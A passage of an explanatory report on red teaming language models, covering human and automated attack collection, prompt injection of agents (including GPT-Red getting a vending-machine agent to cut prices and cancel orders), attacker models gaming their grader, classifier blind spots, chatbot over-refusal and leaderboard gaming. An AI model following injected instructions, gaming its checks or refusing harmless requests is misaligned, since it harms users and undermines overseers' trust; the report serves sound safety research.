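| The same, plus three rounds of adversarial messages | 14 | 35 |

One likely reason is that the classifier got few new examples of safe messages that look offensive. The new offensive messages often looked harmless, and the new safe messages came from friendly small talk.

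### When the attacker is wrong

In that experiment, the writer alone decided whether a message was offensive. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) added checks by other people. Its models performed natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Each writer received a passage and a verdict, such as "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that deserved this verdict but that the model would judge differently. When the model appeared to fail, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled any disagreement.

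| Round | Statements the model appeared to get wrong | Errors that other people confirmed | Share of apparent errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

In the last two rounds, checking did not confirm about half of the model's apparent errors. In these cases, the writer may have made a mistake, or the statement may have been ambiguous. Training on these statements without checking them would have taught the model many answers that people dispute. Checking may become more important as a model improves, because real failures become rarer while writers keep making mistakes.

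People needed an average of 199 seconds to produce a confirmed model failure in the first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction and other sources. Retraining explains only part of the second-round increase, because the researchers had also switched to a more capable type of model.

Training on all three rounds raised one model's accuracy on the adversarial test from 32.8%, about what guessing would achieve, to 53.7%. Its accuracy on two ordinary tests changed by less than half a percentage point. The model scored 49.7% on statements by writers whose work was not in the training data, so most of the improvement did not come from learning the habits of particular writers.

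### Attacks compared with ordinary examples

A developer with a fixed budget can't tell from these results whether to spend it on attacks or on ordinary examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared the two by randomly assigning writers to three groups. Each writer read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model's answers. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

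The researchers trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary questions. Adversarial training usually helped on other adversarial tests. On three such tests, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often when it had trained on questions that fooled BERT than when it had trained on ordinary questions.

On a wider range of tests, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. On 9 of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of them it did better by more than 10 points. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, it gave exactly the right answer 56.4% of the time after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on a random selection of questions from people trying to fool it, and 42.6% after training only on the questions that had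 fooled it.

The selection of questions helps to explain this. BERT appears to have been good at finding dates, so writers had a reason to avoid asking for them. In test sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those from people trying to fool BERT and 50 of those that succeeded. Writers therefore asked fewer of these ordinary questions, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed more of them. A model trained on the remaining questions sees few examples of things people often ask.

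In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether more rounds would help. They returned to natural language inference but used only ten passages, so that writers could cover each one thoroughly. For 20 rounds, one group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group produced 550 statements a round. Experts wrote a separate test without trying to fool any particular model.

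Training on ordinary examples worked best for the first four rounds, but then its gains levelled off. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against its own updated versions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the adversarial examples covered a wider range of words and sentence structures. Collecting twice as many ordinary examples for the same money would probably have added little by then.

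The advantage shrank when the researchers trained a newer model on the same data. It scored 85.8% when trained on the attacks on the updated model and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary examples. On outside datasets, all the training methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. Many rounds of attacks can therefore cover a small subject well, but these writers produced about 700 usable examples for each passage, which isn't feasible for every subject a chatbot might discuss.

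### Thousands of attacks on a chatbot

The NLI and question-answering tasks had definite right answers, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Anthropic faced this problem when it collected attacks as part of its wider rating operation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 workers in the United States make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from chatbots. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

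The researchers tested chatbots of three sizes, with four kinds of training or prompting. They trained a reward model on workers' choices in conversations with one of the chatbots, then used it to score how harmless every chatbot's replies were. By this score, larger chatbots trained with RLHF were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other kinds showed no such trend.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the RLHF chatbots were trained to score highly on the same reward model used to measure them. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with chatbot size.

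Reviewers often disagreed with the attackers' ratings. Three reviewers judged each of 1,000 attacks, and agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. A worker without training in chemistry can see that a chatbot has given instructions for making a drug, but can't tell whether they would work.

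### How pay and instructions shape the attacks

About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks Anthropic collected. Some used templates, such as a request for an insult in which they changed only the target and the insult's first letter. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded, so they could earn more per hour by using a template to finish conversations faster.

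Paying writers for each confirmed failure can also encourage them to repeat known tricks instead of looking for new kinds of failure. Suppose the payment is $1. If a known trick takes 2 minutes and works 80% of the time, a writer who repeats it earns $24 an hour. If looking for a new kind of failure takes 20 minutes and succeeds 20% of the time, the writer earns 60 cents an hour. The developer would have to pay $40 for each new kind of failure to make the search equally profitable.

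| Project | How writers were rewarded | Who confirmed a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Points with no cash value, plus bonuses for good effort | The writer |
| Nie and colleagues | Standard pay, plus a bonus for each confirmed failure | Two or three other people |
| Kaushik and colleagues | $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each that fooled the model | Other people, for about a fifth of the questions |
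| Wallace and colleagues | Pay above the US minimum wage, plus a bonus for each confirmed failure | At least three other people |
| Ganguli and colleagues | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour | The writer, with three reviewers for a sample |

Frequent retraining gives writers less reason to repeat old tricks, because those tricks stop working. Nie and colleagues also switched at random among several versions of their model, so that writers could not rely on the weaknesses of any one version. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an ordinary question to edit, which would keep the attacks closer to what people usually ask.

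None of these measures ensures that writers think of every kind of harm. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, but none of the workers' attacks asked for harmful code. Anthropic's researchers also got harmful replies by asking a chatbot to play a malicious character, a kind of attack missing from the workers' data. The researchers had kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, so the workers largely chose their own topics.

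### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for the chatbot Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A worker saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on these judgements and other reward models on ordinary comparisons of responses, then used their combined scores to train Sparrow. When people tried to make the trained chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

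The researchers collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier chatbot to see whether narrow instructions helped. In about half, workers targeted a specific rule. In the rest, they tried to get the chatbot to say anything harmful, with the rules listed as examples. Workers were more likely to get the chatbot to break a rule when they were targeting it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people looking for harm in general seldom thought of, even though it was on their list.

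The open instruction was still useful because at least 3% of those conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. A developer can use open attacks to find new kinds of harm, then write rules for them and collect enough examples of each.

Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these subjects to protect workers' well-being. They also suspected that many of the people who compared ordinary answers had never worked with the rules, and so unknowingly preferred answers that broke them.

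### Trying to make a failure almost impossible

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a much simpler task to see how far adversarial training could reduce failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a system that continued short stories without injuring any characters. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected it if it seemed to describe an injury. The injuries stood in for catastrophic mistakes that a future AI system must never make.

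Contractors first wrote injuries that the classifier missed, and a language model paraphrased them to produce more examples. Contractors then used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After training on all three kinds of attack, the classifier was harder to fool:

| Average time to find a missed injury | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
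|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

An ordinary test showed no improvement between the original classifier and the final one. Among about 100,000 story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and each classifier missed two of them. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.26% of injuries at the 95% confidence level. The test was too small to detect a difference that did appear in the time contractors took to find a failure.

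Doubling that time is still far from making failure almost impossible. Someone using the tool 40 hours a week could find about 92 failures a week in the final classifier, compared with about 185 in the original. However, the injuries that got through were less severe and more often implied than stated. The improvement applies to attacks like those used in training, so someone with a new approach might find failures faster.

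Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious, and it discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers liked the resulting stories about as much as unfiltered ones, because the system could try another sentence when one was rejected. A chatbot has less room for such caution, because if it refuses a harmless question, answering a different one doesn't help the user.

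### From offensive replies to harmful actions

By 2025, people were attacking agents that could read private data and make payments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their operators' rules in 44 realistic situations. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including some in which agents opened data without permission or carried out forbidden financial transactions.

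The collection contains about 46 times as many attack attempts as Anthropic's 2022 collection. An agent's mistake can now also cause harm directly, even if nobody reads what it writes. Many attacks now hide instructions in material an agent reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker may be someone other than the user.

About 3.3% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The agents date from early 2025, so the success rates may not apply to newer ones, but developers still have to plan for attackers who can keep trying.

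### How labels taught chatbots to be evasive

Training on data from attacks teaches a model what to avoid, but often not what to do instead. When Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful of two replies, the other counted as the preferred one. Suppose a user asks how to get revenge on a colleague. If one reply suggests a cruel trick and the other says only "I can't help with that", the refusal becomes the preferred reply. A third reply might explain why revenge could backfire and suggest ways to deal with the dispute, but the model learns nothing about its value if no worker sees it.

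In the 2022 attacks, the most resistant chatbots wrote 16 replies and used a reward model to choose the least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues observed that these chatbots tended to avoid harm by being evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described a similar problem in Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

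The workers' judgements were reasonable for the choices they had, since a refusal is usually better than harmful advice. But training applied the same preference to requests that the workers had not judged. How far it spreads depends partly on how heavily the developer penalises harm. Suppose a model treats a request as having a 5% chance of being malicious. A useful answer earns 1 point if the request is innocent and loses *c* points if it is malicious, while a refusal earns nothing. The average reward for answering is

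$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times c$$

If the penalty *c* is 10, answering earns 0.45 points on average. If *c* is 30, answering loses 0.55 points on average, so training favours refusal even though 95% of the people asking have an innocent reason. The break-even penalty is 19. The developer who chooses the penalty is deciding how many innocent people should go without an answer to stop one malicious person from getting one.

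Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harm" undefined and relied on each worker's judgement. A small group of workers wrote most of the attacks, so they had a disproportionate influence on what the reward model learned to classify as harmful.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest* to test for this problem. It contains 250 harmless prompts that might seem dangerous and 200 dangerous ones, so a model cannot do well just by answering everything.

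Meta's Llama 2, with its original default instructions, fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers chose prompts likely to cause mistakes, as an attacker would, so the results don't show how often Llama 2 refused ordinary questions. The test is also small. By the 3/*n* rule, even a model that answered all 250 prompts could refuse up to 1.2% of similar ones.

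*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger successor, with 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote to resemble harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This suggests that many models had become safer mainly by becoming more cautious about everything, rather than by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

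Over-refusal on ordinary traffic can be much lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to block jailbreaks. An early version refused too many harmless questions, but an improved one raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. At ten million prompts a day, that would still be about 38,000 extra refusals. Neither figure includes the chatbot's own refusals.

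### Attempts to reduce it

One way to discourage evasive replies is to change what raters reward. When Anthropic evaluated its *Constitutional AI* models, it told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. Anthropic also included helpfulness ratings when it trained its reward models, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise seem ideal.

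A developer who adds a thousand disguised threats to a classifier's training data can also add harmless messages that use the same words. This would have addressed the imbalance in the 2019 experiment on offensive messages, where the added safe examples came from ordinary small talk.

OpenAI has also moved away from deciding whether to answer based mainly on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. If someone asks how a toxic gas forms, the chatbot can explain which household products not to mix without giving instructions for producing the gas. OpenAI reported that this made the model safer and more helpful, especially on questions that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. The approach still depends on people or models correctly judging how much detail is dangerous.

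The same refusal can be a mistake under one set of rules and correct under another. Sparrow's rules forbade medical advice, so Glaese and colleagues counted declining a medical question as correct. A developer that wants its chatbot to help people understand their test results would label the same refusal a failure. More attacks and raters could show how consistently each chatbot follows its rules, but the developer still has to decide whether it should answer such questions.

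## Experiments in which models write adversarial examples

Anthropic relied on hundreds of workers to write attacks on its models in 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a second model to pick out the offensive answers. This method lets developers try far more attacks, but people still have to define harm and supply the examples from which the second model learns to recognise it.

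### The automated loop

Systems differ in their details, but most follow these steps:

1. People decide what counts as harm, then label examples of it or write criteria for an AI judge.
2. The developer builds a classifier from the labels or criteria.
3. An attacking model writes inputs, and the target model answers them.
4. The classifier scores each answer for harm.
5. Training rewards the attacker for inputs that led to harmful answers and, in many newer systems, for inputs that differ from its earlier ones.
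6. The developer trains the target to handle the successful attacks better, and the search starts again.

Perez and colleagues built an early version without the last step. They used a classifier trained on conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. At first, they simply asked the attacking model for questions to ask someone. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive.

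They then trained the attacker to provoke offensive answers. The best-scoring version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker can use three kinds of attack, which succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and scores 1 point for each success. It averages 0.6 points per attempt if it always uses the first, but only 0.5 if it uses all three equally often. Training therefore makes the first attack more and more common, and the developer learns little about the other two weaknesses.

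A variety term changes the calculation. Suppose the reward is now the chance of success multiplied by 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attack. Once the attacker has used the first attack, its options are:

| Next attempt | Chance of success | Similarity to the first attempt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, slightly reworded | 60% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Second attack | 50% | 0.2 | 0.40 |
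| Third attack | 40% | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The second attack now earns the highest reward. Over three attempts, an attacker that repeats the first attack succeeds 1.8 times on average. One that uses each kind once succeeds 1.5 times, but each success exposes a different weakness.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward of this kind in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no test of whether an answer had met it. The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its previous ones. One version measured only differences in style, so that a change of topic would not count as a new tactic. The researchers also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks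 look different by padding them with irrelevant text.

They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. These were the results for attacks meant to produce unsafe answers, with higher variety scores meaning less similar attacks:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
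| Also rewarded for overall variety | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates come from OpenAI's Moderation API, which classifies harmful text. The API also supplied half of the success reward for the two attackers in the lower rows, so the researchers had trained these attackers to raise the same score they used to measure them. When the researchers instead checked whether answers met the assigned goals, these two attackers succeeded only about 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to get answers that the API would flag, whatever the goal. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can earn rewards by exploiting weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

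Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, generated varied attacks without training the attacking model. They made a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other, and kept one attack in each of the 100 cells. A language model repeatedly took an attack from one cell and rewrote it to fit another. An AI judge compared the target model's answers to the new attack and to the one already in that cell, and the system kept the attack that had produced the more harmful answer.

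Near-copies could still fill many cells, so the researchers discarded rewrites that were too close to the original. Without this filter, 99% of the final attacks worked instead of 92%, but their wording overlapped far more. The grid spreads the search across the harms the researchers listed, but it has no cells for harms they didn't think of.

### Comparisons with human attackers

Perez and colleagues compared their attackers with the paid workers whose conversations had trained the classifier. One version of the trained attacker wrote questions about as varied as the workers' and about as likely to get an offensive answer. But the people and models found partly different failures. About 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the trained attackers. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive answers, 37 did not appear in the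 workers' data.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using data from Crucible, a public website where people try to break protected language models. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The platform could verify each solution automatically, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

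Those figures probably overstate the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program for the task may already have been better attackers. The researchers also labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up lowered the manual success rate. More than half of the automated cases also included manual sessions. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful users working by hand were often about five times as fast as those using automation. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

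*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares attack methods that people devised with methods that a model proposed. Its system chose from a library of methods to attack Llama 3.1, and succeeded 75% of the time with the human methods and 78% with the model's. Using both did better than using either alone, which again suggests that the two kinds exploit different weaknesses.

The strongest recent evidence for automated attackers comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to attack agents by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what the agents read. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked agents. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write an attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the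 target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still.

GPT-Red also worked outside these scenarios. An AI agent ran an office vending machine at OpenAI, and GPT-Red got the agent to cut a price, order an expensive item to sell cheaply, and cancel another customer's order.

The comparison used the human attackers' average success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cautions that open competitions attract many beginners, so an average can understate what skilled attackers can do. Counting attempts can instead favor the human attackers, since a program may make thousands of quick attempts in the time a person makes ten careful ones. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider.

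### Learning from more than one opponent

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it train at the same time. The attacker can change only material that a real outsider could reach, such as one search result or one email, and it gets no reward if it breaks this limit. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task. This discourages over-refusal, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious doesn't finish the task.

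In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Perez's attacker had. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied, without a separate reward for variety. Attacks developed against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender.

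### How much the target improves

Successful attacks are most useful to a developer if training on them also stops attacks that the developer hasn't seen. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama 2 chatbot on 1,200 of their attacks, each paired with a refusal. On 300 other attacks that the same method had produced for the original chatbot, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained chatbot to look for remaining weaknesses, 39% of the new attacks succeeded.

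The retrained chatbot's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and a reward model rated it only slightly less helpful. These measures might not reveal whether it had become too quick to refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the model resisted 95.9% of attempts in one difficult class of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In a new search for attacks, based on the 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks.

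OpenAI changed much else between those two models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that kept learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the people who wrote the competition's attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

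### How blind spots pass into the examples

An automated search for adversarial examples relies on a classifier to flag harmful outputs. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, the attacking model gets no reward for eliciting it, so few examples of it reach the target model's training data.

Suppose a chatbot is as easy to provoke into insulting people as into giving dangerous medical advice. The raters who labelled the classifier's training data had no medical knowledge, so the classifier flags 90% of the insults but only 10% of the dangerous advice. If the first search produces 500 harmful answers of each kind, the classifier flags 450 insults and 50 pieces of dangerous advice, so 90% of the developer's new training data is insults.

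The next search will probably be even more lopsided toward insults, because attacks that produce them score nine times as high. A variety term may not correct this. With the reward used earlier, an insult attack that is 0.8 similar to a previous one still scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, while an entirely new attack that produces dangerous advice scores at most 0.10. When the developer trains the chatbot to stop insulting people, the measured attack success rate falls sharply, even though the medical advice is as dangerous as before.

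Raters can have gaps of this kind on technical subjects, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends comparing their ratings with experts' to find the gaps. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the classifier flags an answer, so that it misses fewer harmful answers, though it would then flag more harmless ones.

Some searches don't need people to label harmful answers because a program can check the result. Perez and colleagues used this kind of check to find 1,709 answers that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the chatbot's training data. But an attacker can exploit mistakes in the checking program. In one of OpenAI's exercises, a rule banned emoji, symbols and pictograms, and the program counted an ordinary answer in Chinese as a violation, so the attacker could earn a reward without making the target break the rule.

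### Checking classifiers against people

Developers can estimate how much a classifier misses by having people judge the same answers. Samvelyan and colleagues did this for 100 answers. Two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and a safety classifier called Llama Guard 78%. With only 100 answers, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Agreement was worse in cybersecurity, a specialised subject, where an automatic test counted all their attacks as successful but human experts counted only 80% to 94%, depending on the target.

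Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, made a more detailed comparison. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack and judged 48 of them harmful. The team then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same answers. Four of them made these errors:

| Evaluator | Harmful answers missed, out of 48 | Other answers wrongly flagged, out of 992 |
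|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases used in refusals | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's Moderation service | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI's service flagged 58 answers, or 5.6%, close to the 4.6% that the researcher judged harmful. But only 13 of the 58 were among those the researcher judged harmful. An overall success rate can therefore look about right even when the classifier has flagged mostly the wrong answers.

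Many of the misses were misinformation, which the service has no category for. More careful raters would not have fixed this, because the gap was in the definition of harm. The service also flagged 32 apparent refusals by one of the models, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer who used those as examples of failure would train the model not to refuse.

The best evaluator was a language model given written criteria and a yes-or-no question. Its agreement with the researcher's labels, corrected for chance, was 0.81, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI's service. But one researcher made all the labels, and could tell whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Someone with different knowledge might have labelled some answers differently. The study also did not trace the classifiers' errors back to the raters whose labels had trained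 them.

Newer AI judges can disagree widely too. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes tests of agents that use several online services, with two AI judges assessing the same scenarios. Claude Opus 5 judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had caused harm in 46.0% of scenarios, while GPT-5.6 judged that it had in 23.6%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 16.4% from Opus 5 and 19.6% from GPT-5.6. The gap between the two agents was about 30 points according to Opus 5 and 4 points according to GPT-5.6. Each judge found harm less often than the other did for the agent from its own developer, although GPT-5.6 also gave lower figures for two agents from other companies.

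Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whoever built their tools. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that eight of the practitioners interviewed included some human evaluation but had no common standard for choosing evaluators. One hired Mechanical Turk workers to check whether a classifier's labels could be trusted, while others relied on students or colleagues.

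An auditor who reads only flagged answers will find false alarms but no missed harms. Reading the answers on which classifiers disagree is more productive. In Wan and colleagues' data, the eight evaluators disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The auditor also needs a random sample of the answers that every classifier passed, since a harm that none of them recognises would cause no disagreement. Even if 300 answers in that sample were all harmless, by the 3/*n* rule about 1% of the rest could still be harmful.

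## Evidence from public voting and deployed chatbots

Chatbot users far outnumber paid raters, and they judge answers to their own questions, while paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's. Developers can use this feedback from users to train and choose models. In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each had problems with a model that users had seemed to like.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public vote on chatbots takes place on a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or marking both as bad. The names appear only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

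Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it would be hard to hold so many different people to one rubric. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three votes each.

The site fits Bradley and Terry's formula to the votes, with a score for each model instead of each answer. It publishes the scores on the scale that chess players use:

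$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(S_B-S_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win 52%.

The site also calculates a margin of error for each score, which gives a range. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. If one model scores 1250 ± 10 and another 1265 ± 8, their ranges overlap, so the second doesn't lower the first model's rank. Chiang and colleagues paired closely matched models more often, because those contests are the hardest to settle, and then reweighted the votes to correct for the uneven pairing.

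To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of contests again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Those errors favoured the weaker model. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo the win in 81% of the sampled contests against a small Llama 2 model, while the experts gave it 87% or 89%. Ignoring ties, those win rates imply a lead of about 250 rating points with voters and 330 to 370 with the experts.

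The researchers also tried to detect people who voted without paying attention, such as someone who types "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, their test caught 13 of 25 such users and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 ordinary ones.

### Adjusting for style

In August 2024, the group that ran the site tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds a term for each feature of style to the formula. With length alone, it becomes

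$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = r_A - r_B + \gamma z$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the models' scores before conversion to the chess scale, and *z* is a standardised version of

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so an extra 20 tokens counts for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but for very little when they have 500 and 520. The computer estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, γ rises, and models that write long answers get lower scores than they would without this adjustment.

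The full version covered length, headings, bold text and lists. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the others were 0.031 or less. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time when the two models are equally good. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

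Some models moved a long way in the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, because longer answers may win by being better, as OpenAI's longer summaries may have in 2020. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Arena, as the site is now called, says a later adjustment for the emotional tone of answers has the same weakness.

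### Private tests and published scores

A developer can also gain an advantage by choosing which version of a model to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under codenames. Meta tested 27 on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer could see the scores of all its own versions and publish only the one it preferred.

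The highest of several scores is usually too high, because each score is partly luck. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the highest score will be about 22 points above the model's true level on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The site's operators replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the two scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer who published only the 1069 would still have appeared above those four models. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

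How much developers gain from private testing is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena objected that they depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the versions' scores. Arena calculated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

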